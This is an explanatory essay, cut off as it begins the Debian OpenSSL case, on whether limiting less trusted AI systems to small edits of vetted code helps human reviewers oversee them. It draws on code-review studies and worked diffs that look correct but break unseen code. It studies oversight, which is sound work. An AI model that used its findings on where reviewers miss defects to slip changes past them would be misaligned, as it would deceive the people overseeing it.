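# Reviewing AI edits to trusted artifacts versus reviewing AI output made from scratch

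## What does a reviewer check in an edit, and what in a new artifact?

In code review, someone other than the author reads source code, usually before it joins the codebase, the shared files from which a team builds its software. Most reviews today cover a change to a working program rather than a whole program. Lawyers review tracked changes in a contract in much the same way.

AI systems can edit trusted artifacts, and they can also write whole programs, documents and configuration files from scratch. AI safety researchers have proposed restricting less trusted systems to editing trusted work, so that people need to read only what is new. How much this restriction helps oversight depends on what a reviewer has to establish in each case. A baseline is the version of an artifact that people have checked and accepted. A bounded edit is a change to a baseline within limits set in advance, such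 as the number of lines or files, or the purpose of the change. From-scratch output is a whole artifact that an AI system produces with no vetted earlier version to compare it with.

### One function, reviewed twice

Suppose a library's software contains a short function that computes the fine for a late book, and that a programmer reviewed and accepted it last year. The library now decides to forgive the first two days, and an AI system makes the change. The reviewer sees a diff, a display of the lines removed (marked with a minus) and added (marked with a plus) between two versions:

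```diff
 def late_fee(days_late, daily_rate, cap):
-    if days_late <= 0:
+    grace_days = 2
+    if days_late <= grace_days:
         return 0
     fee = days_late * daily_rate
     return min(fee, cap)
```

Three lines differ. Before approving them the reviewer must establish that:

- the library asked for a two-day grace period, and the edit does nothing else;
- the new condition is right at its edge, so that a book exactly two days late costs nothing;
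- the lines below still do what the library wants (a book three days late now owes three days' fine, not one, which may or may not be the intention);
- no other part of the program relies on the old rule, or already subtracts the grace days before it calls this function;
- the tests cover the new rule.

The reviewer does not have to ask whether fines should have a cap, or whether the rate is in cents or dollars. An earlier reviewer settled those points, or at least had the chance to.

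Now suppose the library had no such function, and the AI system writes one in a new file:

```python
def late_fee(days_late, daily_rate, cap):
    grace_days = 2
    if days_late <= grace_days:
        return 0
    fee = days_late * daily_rate
    return min(fee, cap)
```

The resulting function is the same, character for character. The questions about the grace period remain, but now nothing in the function has a history, and the reviewer must also establish that:

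- the program needs this function and does not already have one that does the job;
- the inputs mean what the calling code takes them to mean (does `days_late` count days on which the library was closed?);
- the cap applies to each book and not to each member, or the other way round;
- the function sits in the right file, under a sensible name, with tests for all of its behaviour;
- somebody will maintain it.

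For six lines, the difference is perhaps a few minutes. The rule is attractive because a three-line edit to a six-thousand-line file is still only three lines to review.

Google roughly follows this division. Its engineers call a review of entirely new code a "greenfield" review, the least common kind. New projects generally go through an extensive design review, separate from the code review. The code reviewer then checks that the interface matches the agreed design, that tests cover the whole interface, and that the code has owners and enough documentation. Reviewers of modifications still ask some greenfield questions, including whether the change is necessary and whether it improves the codebase. Google's practice suggests that output made from scratch is easier to review when people have agreed on the design beforehand.

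### How change-based review works

The author of a change edits a private copy of the code and uploads a snapshot with a written description. The review tool compares the snapshot with the codebase and displays the diff. If automated checks don't reject the change, one or more reviewers read it and comment on particular lines. The author revises and uploads again until a reviewer approves. At Google, a reviewer approves the change by marking it "looks good to me", and the author may then commit it, which makes it part of the codebase. On GitHub, a website that hosts much of the world's open-source software, a contributor works on a copy of the project and sends a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before they merge it.

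Approval of a code change at Google combines three judgements. One engineer confirms that the code is correct and comprehensible, an owner of that part of the codebase confirms that it belongs there, and someone with a qualification in the programming language confirms that it follows the house style. Often a single person makes all three. Google also asks authors to keep changes small, at about 200 lines, and lets reviewers reject changes that are too large. An ordinary Google change is therefore something like a bounded edit, although the bound is a convention and is meant for human authors.

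In 1976 Michael Fagan formalised the code inspection, a procedure with planning, an overview, individual preparation, a meeting, rework and follow-up. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes what replaced it. Open-source projects, whose members seldom worked in the same place, mailed changes to each other until the late 2000s, and companies and projects then built tools to manage this. Inspections were also slow. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird) cites an estimate that scheduling wasted a fifth of the time an inspection took. The meeting was the most expensive part of an inspection, yet it seems to have contributed little. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) lists several studies in which meetings did not improve defect detection and one in which they did.

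When the review procedure changed, so did what reviewers read. Inspectors read the material in front of them line by line. Baum and Schneider's *On the Need for a New Generation of Code Review Tools* describes change-based review as the dominant style in industry. In this style, the change determines what the reviewer reads, so nobody ever has to read the whole program at one sitting. Confidence in the program rests on a long series of separate approvals, given by reviewers who more or less took the rest of the program for granted.

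### What reviews are for, and what they find

Programmers most often say they review code to find defects. When Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 developers and testers at Microsoft, 44% gave this as their top reason, and 39% chose improving code that already works, by making it more readable or consistent. Respondents also valued review for spreading knowledge of the code, keeping the team aware of changes and giving more than one person a sense of owning each part. Some managers wanted to be sure that nobody could secretly alter the software, which is close to the motive for AI oversight. The early employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to make developers write code that others could understand.

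The comments reviewers write look different. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments by subject and found that 78 (14%) were about defects and 165 (29%) were about improvements. The second most common category was requests for explanation and the answers to them. Of the 78 defect comments, 65 concerned logical slips such as a forgotten special case, six raised high-level problems, and five concerned security. Five security comments give little reason to assume that ordinary review would catch a subtle and harmful change. They don't show that reviewers are bad at security, though, because nobody knows how many security problems the code contained.

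Comments are an imperfect measure, because a comment may be a question or a joke. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, instead counted the problems that review teams agreed on, 388 in nine industrial reviews and 371 in 23 student reviews. They separated functional defects, which may cause the system to fail when it runs, from what they call evolvability defects, which make code harder to understand or modify, more error-prone or less compliant with standards. About 75% of the findings did not affect the software's visible behaviour. But the programmers had already removed some functional defects by testing their code before the review, so the ratio reflects which defects were left to find as much as which ones reviewers are good at finding.

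Beller and colleagues classified more than 1,400 changes that code authors made in response to review in two open-source projects, a toolkit for monitoring software quality and a simulator of molecular motion. About three quarters of the changes again concerned maintainability (69% to 81% across their samples). Bug fixes went through review with fewer changes than new functionality did. The developers attributed this to the amount of code involved, which is plausible, though new functionality also leaves more open to dispute.

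Reviewers may focus more on functional correctness when an AI agent wrote the change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites Haider and Zimmermann's analysis of comments on pull requests written by AI coding agents. Functional correctness was the most common theme, ahead of restructuring, documentation and style. The researchers had no comparison group of human-written changes, and they used a language model to label the comments, checking its labels against those of one human annotator. Agents may make more functional mistakes, or reviewers may look harder for them when they know an agent wrote the code.

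### Counting what gets through

These figures all describe what reviewers noticed, but what they missed matters more for oversight and requires a different measure. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli define review effectiveness as the number of defects found divided by the number of defects in the change. Review efficiency is the number of defects found per hour of reviewing. An escaped defect is one that remains after the review.

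Suppose two reviewers check a change that has ten defects. The first finds six in two hours, for an effectiveness of 60% and an efficiency of three defects an hour. The second skims the change in half an hour and finds four. This raises efficiency to eight defects an hour but lowers effectiveness to 40%, and six defects escape instead of four. A team short of time may reasonably prefer the faster review, but a team that fears a single serious defect should not.

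The quantities are related in a simple way:

escaped defects = defects present × (1 − effectiveness)

A rule that confines an AI system to edits could reduce escaped defects because edits might contain fewer defects or because reviewers might find a larger share of them. If an edit has two defects and the reviewer finds half, one escapes. If a new file has ten defects and the reviewer finds 60%, four escape, even though that reviewer found a larger share. But the comparison has to cover the same amount of work. If it takes five such edits to do the work of the new file, five defects escape, one more than with the file.

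Outside an experiment, nobody can compute effectiveness, because nobody knows how many defects were present. Researchers therefore plant errors, known as seeded defects, and count how many the reviewers find. Baum and colleagues did this with changes from an open-source program. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a programmer or an AI system would really make.

### The claim in four parts

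The claim examined here is that people oversee an AI system better when it is only allowed to make bounded edits to a baseline than when it produces output from scratch. This claim combines four statements, any of which could be true while the others are false.

1. *There is less new material to read.* In lines this is true by construction, provided that the AI system keeps within its limit. The saving in effort assumes further that reading time depends on the number of changed lines. It often does not: 91% of the developers whom Bacchelli and Bird surveyed said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and one remarked that even a small change in unfamiliar code may require reading far more than the change. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* tells reviewers who lack context to open the whole file.

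2. *Reviewers find more of what is wrong in it.* The assumption here is that attention saved on the rest of the artifact goes into the change, and that the faults are visible there. Baum and colleagues did measure higher effectiveness on small changes. A short new file is also small, though, so an advantage of size is not yet an advantage of editing. There are also delocalised defects, which a reader can find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. If another module of the library's program already subtracts two grace days, the three-line diff above is wrong and looks perfectly correct.

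3. *The unchanged part keeps its earlier assurance.* For this to hold, somebody must really have checked the baseline, and the edit must not alter what the old lines do. In the library example the line that multiplies days by rate is untouched, yet after the edit the fine jumps from nothing to three days' worth overnight. As for the checking, Beller and colleagues examined more than 30 established open-source projects that claimed to review code continuously, and only two lived up to it. Many of the others reviewed mostly the work of newcomers. Even a sound baseline may lose its standing as approved edits accumulate.

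4. *A bad change is easy to undo.* This assumes that somebody notices the fault before other work comes to depend on the change. Engineers at Google can prepare a rollback, a change that reverses an earlier one, in seconds, although it still needs a review. They have also seen developers start to rely on new code very soon after its arrival, so that a rollback sometimes breaks the work of others. Nor does restoring the old text reverse what the program did in the meantime: the library can have its former function back at once, but it must still find and repay the members whom it overcharged.

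## Do reviewers catch more when a change is smaller?

In their experiment with seeded defects, Baum and colleagues asked each participant to review one small change and then two large ones. Fifty people finished, 46 of them professional developers. All three changes came from jEdit, an open-source text editor that none of the participants had worked on. The small change let users rearrange columns in the file browser. Large change A moved various file-system tasks to a newer programming interface, and large change B let users combine whole-word search with pattern search.

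Participants read the changes in a web browser, with the old version on the left and the new one on the right, much as they would on GitHub. They could expand the view to a whole method (a named block of code that does one job) but could not open the rest of the program, which they did not need to notice the defects. The defects ranged from simple ones, such as a misspelled message, to hard ones, such as code that might stall when several tasks ran at once. The researchers asked participants to look only for correctness errors and set no time limit.

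| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Defects present | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Mean number found | 1.76 | 3.16 | 3.5 |
| Share found | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Mean time in minutes | 8.5 | 23.9 | 26.9 |
| Lines read per hour | about 220 | about 1,230 | about 520 |
| Defects found per 1,000 lines | 57 | 6.4 | 15 |

The last two rows follow from the averages above them. Reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in each of the large ones. But these averages depend heavily on which defects the researchers planted, and three easy ones would raise the detection rate for any small change. So Baum and colleagues also compared how often reviewers caught a single kind of mistake, two inputs passed in the wrong order, which had been planted once in the small change and twice in change A.

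### The swapped columns

In the small change, the mistake involves a method called `columnMoved`. One file defines the method and another calls it:

```java
void columnMoved(int from, int to)

columnMoved(e.getToIndex(), e.getFromIndex());
```

The method expects the column's old position first and its new position second. The call passes them in the opposite order, so when a user drags the second column to fifth place, the program moves the fifth column to second place. Both positions are whole numbers, so the swap doesn't cause a type error. This is a delocalised defect because each line looks fine by itself, and a reviewer has to compare the call with the method's definition to notice the mistake.

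In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants (76%) found the swap. In change A, between 32% and 40% of reviewers found each of the two swaps, depending on the swap and on whether they reviewed change A before or after change B. The same people reviewed both the small change and change A, so each person's results can also be compared. Of the 25 who reviewed change A immediately after the small change, ten found the swap in the small change but missed one particular swap in change A, and none did the reverse.

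A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is harder to say how much of it is due to size itself. The small change has only three fragments, shown one below the other, so a reader sees the method and the faulty call almost together. Change A has fifteen fragments, and other code can come between the two parts of a defect. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that they classified defects only as delocalised or not, regardless of how far apart the parts were.

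### Overload, or less time per line

Reviewers may catch less in large changes because these overtax working memory, which holds information briefly while a person uses it. Forty-five of the participants took a test in which they memorised letters while doing sums. Those who scored higher tended to find more delocalised defects, but the association was modest (a rank correlation of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). For other defects, it was practically zero. A good working memory seemed to be necessary for finding many delocalised defects but did not guarantee it.

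If overload explained the size effect, the performance of people with less working memory should have dropped the most on the large changes. The researchers found no reliable sign of this. They could not tell whether participants had tried hard on the large changes and failed, or had put in less effort.

Time is the more promising explanation. In the researchers' model of all defects found, it was the only factor strong enough to keep, and each extra 15 minutes went with roughly one more defect found. Participants spent about three times as much time on a large change as on the small one, but the large changes were 7 to 16 times as long, so a line in the small change got several times as much attention. People seem to divide their attention by sitting more than by line. If so, limiting the size of an edit helps because it keeps reviewers from spreading one sitting over too much code. It would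 help less when twenty small edits are waiting in a queue, which Baum and colleagues did not test.

The experiment has other limits. The small change always came first because it also served as a warm-up, so fatigue may have lowered the results for the large ones. Participants did tire or lose patience, spending 30 minutes on the first large change and 21 on the second. But they found the swaps in change A about equally often whether it was the first or second large change, so fatigue is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The code was also unfamiliar to everyone, whereas reviewers at work usually know the program. It was unusually bad too, and one participant remarked on rarely seeing code of that quality. People who keep finding defects may read differently from people who expect none.

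Many participants also dropped out. Ninety-two people submitted the small review, and those who left during the large ones had less reviewing practice and had done worse on the small change. The 35% therefore describes the more persistent and probably more able participants, and a typical reviewer might find less in a large change. Perhaps the most serious limit is that there was only one small change, so the 59% is based on just 31 lines and three defects.

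### Where the 200-line rule comes from

Programmers had a recommended review size long before this experiment. In 2006 Smart Bear Software, which sold the review software used by Cisco Systems' developers, finished a ten-month study at Cisco. Fifty developers had reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product, producing data on 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code. The company's summary on AgileConnection, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, recommends reviewing 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, at no more than about 500 lines an hour.

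The evidence for the limit is a graph showing that the number of defects found per 1,000 lines falls steeply once a review exceeds 200 lines. The company treats this number as a measure of effectiveness, but Baum and colleagues define effectiveness as the share of existing defects that reviewers find, and nobody at Cisco knew how many defects existed.

The number of defects found per line can fall as a change gets longer, even if the reviewer catches the same share of them. Suppose a reviewer finds 15 defects in an hour and then stops. That is 50 defects per 1,000 lines if she read 300 lines, but 10 per 1,000 if she read 1,500. If both texts contained 20 defects, she found three quarters of them each time. If the longer text contained 75, she found only a fifth of them. Long changes often include code that the author has merely moved, so there is no reason to expect defects to increase in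 proportion to lines.

The two large changes in the jEdit experiment show the same thing with real reviewers. Participants found 35% of the defects in each change, but Smart Bear's measure would rate their review of change B more than twice as good, because they found more than twice as many defects per 1,000 lines in it as in change A. They also did as well on change A while reading it more than twice as fast, at about 1,230 lines an hour, although Smart Bear suggests that anyone who reads more than 1,000 lines an hour is probably not looking at the code at all.

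*Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* (Conley, 2009) gives several details from the company's full report that the summary omits. The analysts did not fully trust the defect records, so they read the discussions in a random sample of 300 reviews. They counted as a defect any code change that would not have happened without the review, so the count must include many matters of style. They found no defects in 61% of the sampled reviews. In 94% of reviews, reviewers found fewer than 20 defects an hour, whatever the size of the review. If the hourly rate hardly depends on size and reviewers tire after about an hour, the number of defects found per line must fall in long reviews, as in the example above.

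A research team at Lucent Technologies had used Smart Bear's measure earlier, for lack of anything better. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) describes it as always available but inaccurate, because it assumes that all code contains defects at the same density. Reviewing a few hundred lines at a time may still be good advice, and it agrees with the direction of the jEdit results. But the Cisco data do not show that reviewers begin to miss a larger share of defects at 200 lines, or at any other point.

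### Who reads, and how carefully

The Lucent experiment covered 88 inspections over 18 months during the development of a compiler. For each inspection, the researchers randomly chose how many reviewers took part (one, two or four) and whether one team or two inspected the code. They drew the reviewers at random from a group of eleven developers. Neither the number of reviewers nor the number of teams significantly affected how many defects the inspections found.

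The results still varied a great deal from one inspection to the next. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) found that code size explained more of this variation than any other single factor they measured. The presence of two of the eleven reviewers, taken together, explained slightly more than size. The part of the compiler the code belonged to also mattered, although the researchers could not separate its effect from that of who wrote the code.

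The Lucent result, however, concerns the number of defects found, and inspectors of a longer piece of code can find more defects while missing a larger share. Finding 10 of 30 defects is a worse review than finding 4 of 6, even though the count is higher. The importance of size at Lucent is therefore compatible with the jEdit results but does not confirm them. The finding about individual reviewers is more directly useful, because a team that limits an AI system to edits of 50 lines must still choose who reviews them, and that choice may matter as much as the limit.

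*Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting* (Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues, 1999) analysed 340 reviews of specifications, designs and code at another Lucent site, in Nuremberg. It compared how strongly the number of defects found depended on the size of the material and on preparation effort, the total hours reviewers spent reading before they met. In code reviews, preparation had a standardised effect of 0.56, meaning that when preparation rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the number of defects found rose by 0.56 of a standard deviation. The effect of size was only 0.29, even counting its indirect effect through preparation, since people prepare a little longer for longer material. Preparation also mattered far more than size in reviews of specifications, but the two were practically equal in reviews of designs.

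Reviewers in Nuremberg, like those of jEdit, did not spend much more time on longer material. The median piece of code had 1,450 lines, far above any limit that Smart Bear would recommend, and the extra hours that people spent on larger pieces levelled off. Size and preparation are therefore compatible explanations. A large change may be harder to review mainly because reviewers don't prepare for it in proportion to its size.

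Porter and colleagues left preparation time out of their model because long preparation can be a result of finding defects as well as a cause. A reviewer who finds many defects takes longer because they have to think about them and write them down. This probably explains some of the effect measured in Nuremberg. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, chose reading speed as their main variable and studied it in two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The developers in that study were reviewing their own work, which is quite different from overseeing somebody else's.

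### The last file in the list

Even within one change, reviewers do not read everything with the same care. GitHub and similar tools list the changed files in alphabetical order, and most people start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined pull requests from 138 open-source projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments. This held after adjusting for the number of changed lines and for test files, which attract fewer comments and tend to come last.

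The researchers then ran an experiment in which 106 participants reviewed a change of five short files. The first and last files each contained one planted defect, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants. In one of the files, the description said that a shop's customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code tested whether the level was greater than 2, so customers at level 2 got no discount. When this file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last.

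The other defect was a missing instruction that made the program charge British customers the wrong shipping cost. It was found by 52% of participants who saw it in the first file and 43% of those who saw it in the last. That difference could easily be due to chance, so position may have mattered for only one of the two defects. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Most did not believe that position had affected them.

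The whole change was about 250 lines long, well within the usual recommended size. If the effect is general, it gives small edits another advantage, since a one-file edit has no later files in which reviewers might miss more. For larger changes, putting the riskiest file first might be an easy way to help reviewers catch more. Baum and colleagues tested a more ambitious ordering on jEdit, placing related fragments of code together. The results tended to favour this ordering but were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

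Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for signs of these effects in what later happened to the code. They collected 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects, excluding those that changed only one file. They counted a file as defective if the next pull request to change it fixed a bug in it. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position were defective, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. The trend is consistent with the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, but it is slight.

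Their result for size is more surprising. The rate was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, fell to 35% for those with ten, and rose again to over 59% for those with more than twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context. That is possible, but the measure is crude. Teams often make small changes to parts of a program that are already causing problems, and those parts will soon need another fix however well anyone reviews them. The researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in the programmers' messages, and they could not see how many defects reviewers had caught before approval. Reviewers' behaviour also doesn't easily explain the sudden dip at ten files. These data justify caution about very small changes, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment with known defects.

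### One job in two parts

The jEdit experiment compares a small job with two big ones. But a team that limits the size of edits still has to do the same work, in more parts, so it needs to know how reviewing one large change compares with reviewing the same change divided up.

di Biase and colleagues made this comparison in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018). Their 28 participants, a mixture of professional developers and postgraduate students, reviewed about 100 changed lines in a small computer game. The lines did two unrelated things: they gave one of the player's enemies a new way of behaving, and they moved a method shared by all the enemies to a common place. Programmers call such a mixture a tangled change. Half of the participants received it as a single pull request and half as two separate ones. Everybody had first added three features to the game as training,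 so the code was less strange to them than jEdit was to the participants in the other experiment.

The researchers had planted three defects. The 14 people with the tangled pull request found 20 out of a possible 42, and the 14 with separate pull requests found 17. The difference could easily be due to chance, and it is the opposite of what we would expect if splitting helped. Review time was similar, at about 14 minutes for the tangled version and 13 for the separate ones.

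Reviewers of the tangled version did raise more false alarms, six compared with one among reviewers of the separate versions. One reviewer, for example, complained that the code never used a certain variable, when in fact it determined how often a loop ran. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the researchers tested several outcomes and chose not to correct for this. The usual correction for just the three kinds of comment they compared would lower the threshold to about 0.017, and the difference would no longer be significant. Fewer false alarms would save people time, but the evidence that separating changes reduces them is thin.

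Splitting changes may still help. The experiment had 14 people in each group, so it could have detected only a large effect, and its 100-line change was already small. On jEdit, reviewers did much worse with 233 lines than with 31, but they reviewed no change of intermediate size, so the results don't show where between the two the decline begins. If it begins above 100 lines, splitting a 100-line change would not help. An earlier user study by Tao and Kim, which di Biase and colleagues set out to extend, found that students completed review tasks better when the changes had been separated for them.

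Of these experiments, the one that kept the work constant does not support the belief that tangling hides defects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) still describes tangled pull requests as a significant obstacle to finding defects, and many programmers would agree from experience.

### Would new code in small pieces do as well?

If reviewers catch more because a change is small, an AI system doesn't have to be limited to edits. It could write a new program and submit it 50 lines at a time.

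The jEdit experiment gives some reason to think this would work. The small change edited an existing program, but its longest fragment, the method `columnMoved`, was entirely new. Two of the three defects were inside that method, and the third was in a new call to it. Participants had hardly any old lines to compare with the new ones, so they found these defects by carefully reading a short piece of new code. There seems to be no reason they would have done worse if the rest of the program had also been new, provided they did not need to know it.

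This condition often fails for longer programs. Suppose the AI system submits `columnMoved` on Monday and the code that calls it on Tuesday. The method uses its inputs correctly, and the call looks correct too unless the reviewer remembers Monday's code or reopens the file. Splitting up new work can therefore spread a mistake across two reviews when it would have been visible on one screen. Edits to an old program have the same weakness, but people may know how the old program behaves from using it, perhaps for years, which isn't possible with a program that is three days old.

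Reviewing new work in pieces is also similar to reviewing edits. Once a reviewer has accepted the first 50 lines, the next 50 are a bounded edit to that baseline. The team gets whatever benefit comes from short reviews, but the baseline has not yet been proven in use. The team also still has to judge whether the whole design makes sense, which it can't do from any single piece.

None of the experiments described here randomly assigned reviewers to either an edit or an equivalent new artifact. Baum and colleagues varied size, Fregnan and colleagues varied position, and di Biase and colleagues varied how the work was divided. The inspections in Nuremberg came closest because they covered both new and significantly changed material, but Laitenberger and colleagues did not analyse the two separately. Much of the variation in their data remained unexplained, and they named the difference between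 new and changed material as a prime candidate for explaining it.

The missing experiment would not be hard to set up. Researchers could plant defects in a few lines of a file and show it to half the participants as an edit, with those lines marked as changed and the rest as previously accepted. The other half would see the same file as new. The first group would probably find more of the planted defects, since they would know where to look. If the researchers also planted a few defects in the lines marked as accepted, the second group might well find more of those.

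## What do reviewers miss when they see only the changed lines?

In the jEdit experiment, reviewers had everything they needed on the screen to find the planted defects. Reviewers of ordinary changes may need information that isn't shown. A diff can look correct and still be wrong because it breaks an assumption in unchanged code, misses a place that also needed changing, or adds something the program already has.

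### Three diffs that look correct

Suppose the library's software has become slow, and an AI system removes a sort that seems unnecessary:

```diff
 def open_loans(member):
-    return sorted(member.loans, key=due_date)
+    return member.loans
```

The function still returns the right loans. But another file, which the diff does not show, contains this:

```python
def next_reminder(member):
    return open_loans(member)[0]
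```

This function treats the first loan on the list as the one due soonest. After the edit, any loan may be first, so some members get a reminder about the wrong book. A test with a single loan would still pass.

Next, the library introduces student membership, and the AI system adds it to the table of borrowing limits:

```diff
 BORROW_LIMIT = {
     "adult": 12,
     "child": 6,
+    "student": 20,
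 }
```

The new line is exactly what the library asked for. Unfortunately, a different file has a second table, and the AI system did not update it:

```python
RENEWALS = {"adult": 3, "child": 5}
```

The first student who tries to renew a book will crash the program.

Finally, the AI system needs to compare ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, and writes a function that removes the hyphens:

```diff
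+def clean_isbn(text):
+    return text.replace("-", "").strip()
```

The program already had a function for this, under another name:

```python
def normalise_isbn(text):
    return text.replace("-", "").replace(" ", "").upper()
```

Both functions work for most books. But older ISBNs can end in the letter X, and the new function treats x and X as different, so one part of the program may fail to find a book that another part has stored. Even if the functions agreed today, a programmer who later corrected one might not know about the other.

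The omission is probably the hardest of the three to notice, because every line of the student membership diff is right. A reviewer who sees the sort disappear can at least ask who relies on it. In *How I Review LLM-generated Code*, the programmer Keleher gives as a reason not to trust AI-written diffs that they don't show the places the AI failed to update. Keleher seldom opens the surrounding files when a colleague wrote the change, but does for AI-written code, following the logic from file to file and reading the comments on the functions that the new code calls.

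### Defects spread over several places

The best evidence that people miss such defects comes from students who read whole files, not diffs. Around 2000, Alastair Dunsmore, Marc Roper and Murray Wood of the University of Strathclyde ran a series of experiments on inspecting object-oriented code. Such code is organised into classes, which bundle data with the methods that work on it, and a single task often involves several classes. Their paper *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation* concluded that many of the defects the students had trouble finding were delocalised.

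In the first experiment described in Dunsmore's *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (2002), third-year students spent up to two hours reading about 200 lines of Java that extended a library system they had programmed themselves. Two groups, of 18 and 23 students, read versions with ten defects each and found an average of 6.3 and 6.7 defects.

Nine of these twenty defects, counting one that was in both versions twice, required information from outside the 200 lines. Six of the nine were each found by half of the students or fewer, and nobody in either group found the one that both versions shared. Only two of the eleven local defects were as hard to find. The other three of the nine were easier because they clashed with a diagram of the system or with what students knew about libraries, or because a reader could guess what the missing code did.

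One of the harder defects was in a method that was supposed to delete expired video reservations:

```java
if (today.after((Reservation) reservations.elementAt(i)))
```

The line compares today's date with a reservation instead of with the reservation's date. To be sure this is wrong, a reader has to know what `after` expects, what the list contains and that reservations have a `getDate` method, all of which are found in other classes. The code still compiles because `after` accepts any kind of object. Half of the 18 students who had this defect in their code found it.

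Dunsmore also asked professionals which characteristics problematic defects had. Of the 13 who replied, 12 chose information spread across several classes, and none chose a defect that a reader can identify from one method. The sample is very small, but it suggests that professionals have this difficulty as well as students.

The second experiment suggests that giving reviewers access to the rest of the program is not enough. Its 53 students could open all the other code of a hotel booking system and the documentation of Java's standard classes. Half of the planted defects were delocalised. In 90 minutes, the students found between 26% and 34% of the defects, depending on the code and the reading method. Few of those who opened the documentation relevant to a defect then found it. Students who had to write a short specification of every method found slightly more defects than those who read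 as they liked, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Reviewers can't read everything either. According to Dunsmore, following every dependency could easily turn a 200-line inspection into a 2,000-line one. In practice, people choose what to look up and guess the rest.

### What reviewers ask

Reviewers often try to fill the gaps by asking the author. Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018), in *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, sorted 900 discussions from three open-source projects (OpenStack, Android and Qt), each of which began with a reviewer's question. They arrived at seven kinds of information that reviewers wanted:

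- whether an alternative solution would be suitable;
- whether the reviewer had understood the code correctly;
- why the author had made the change, or made it in this way;
- how the surrounding code works and how it uses the changed parts;
- whether the change is necessary or redundant;
- whether somebody with special expertise should help;
- whether to split the change or postpone part of it.

Reviewers' most prominent needs were to assess an alternative and to confirm their understanding. They waited a median of seven hours for an answer, which may tempt a busy reviewer to approve without asking.

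Several of these questions would expose the faults in the library examples. "Who else uses `open_loans`?" is about surrounding code, and "Don't we have a function for this already?" is about necessity. But Pascarella and colleagues could only count questions that reviewers thought of, so their list covers at best part of what reviewers need. Someone who has never heard of the renewals table, for example, has no reason to ask about it.

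### Comments that point outside the change

Experienced reviewers sometimes supply context that a diff lacks. In one pull request that Farrag studied, an AI agent had changed a single file, and the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." The function already existed in the project, in a file the agent had not changed.

To estimate how often review comments refer to code outside the changed files, Farrag used a program to extract the names of files, functions and classes from comments and look them up in the repository as it was before the change. Of 92,042 comments on AI agents' pull requests in 2,034 GitHub repositories, 6.5% named at least one thing outside the changed files. Most of these comments named something the code defines, such as a function or class.

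The odds that a comment pointed outside the change were 1.35 times as high for every tenfold increase in the number of code files (95% interval 1.15 to 1.59). If 6.5% of comments point outside the change in one repository, about 8.6% would in a repository ten times as large. The increase seems to occur mainly between repositories with fewer than 300 code files and those with up to about 3,000. The estimate for larger repositories is too imprecise to show whether the increase continues.

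Accidental matches could explain this finding, because a larger repository contains more names that a word in a comment might match. As a negative control, Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, where any match had to be a coincidence. Only 1.1% of comments matched with one way of choosing the unrelated repository, and 1.4% with another. Accidental matches rose by 0.57 percentage points per tenfold increase in repository size, while the share in the real repositories rose by 2.46 points, leaving 1.89 points that chance does not explain.

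Reviewers of human-written pull requests behave in much the same way. In the 1,845 repositories with comments on both kinds, the odds rose by a factor of 1.41 per tenfold increase for human pull requests and 1.40 for agent ones. The rise was slightly steeper for agents in the main planned comparison, which adjusted for differences between repositories, but not in some of the other analyses. The two groups also overlap. More than half of the comments on agent pull requests were on ones opened from a developer's own account, and some pull requests counted as human may have come from an AI system that left no trace.

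Farrag tested whether agents need more reminders in a large repository because they read only part of it, and found little support for the idea. A simpler explanation is that a large repository contains more existing code to point to, whoever wrote the change.

The 6.5% figure is probably too low. When Farrag checked a sample of 600 comments from both groups, about 82% of the references the program detected on agent pull requests were genuine, but it detected only 59% of the genuine ones. Correcting for both errors would raise the share to roughly 9%. The program can also only look up names, so it would miss a reviewer who wrote that the project already had something similar without naming it.

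More importantly for oversight, the study counts only cases in which a reviewer knew about the other code and mentioned it, so it misses changes that a reviewer approved because nobody remembered the existing function. The comments may matter, since by the end the pull requests had changed about 11% of the outside files that reviewers named. A named file was nearly twelve times as likely to change as another file from the same directory. Some of these were presumably places that the author had left out, although the figures don't show that the comments prompted the corrections.

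### Two lines in Debian's OpenSSL

In 2006, an edit much smaller than most AI systems make weakened the encryption of many computers. It changed Debian's version of OpenSSL, a software library that protects much of the internet's traffic. Debian is a free operating system based on Linux.

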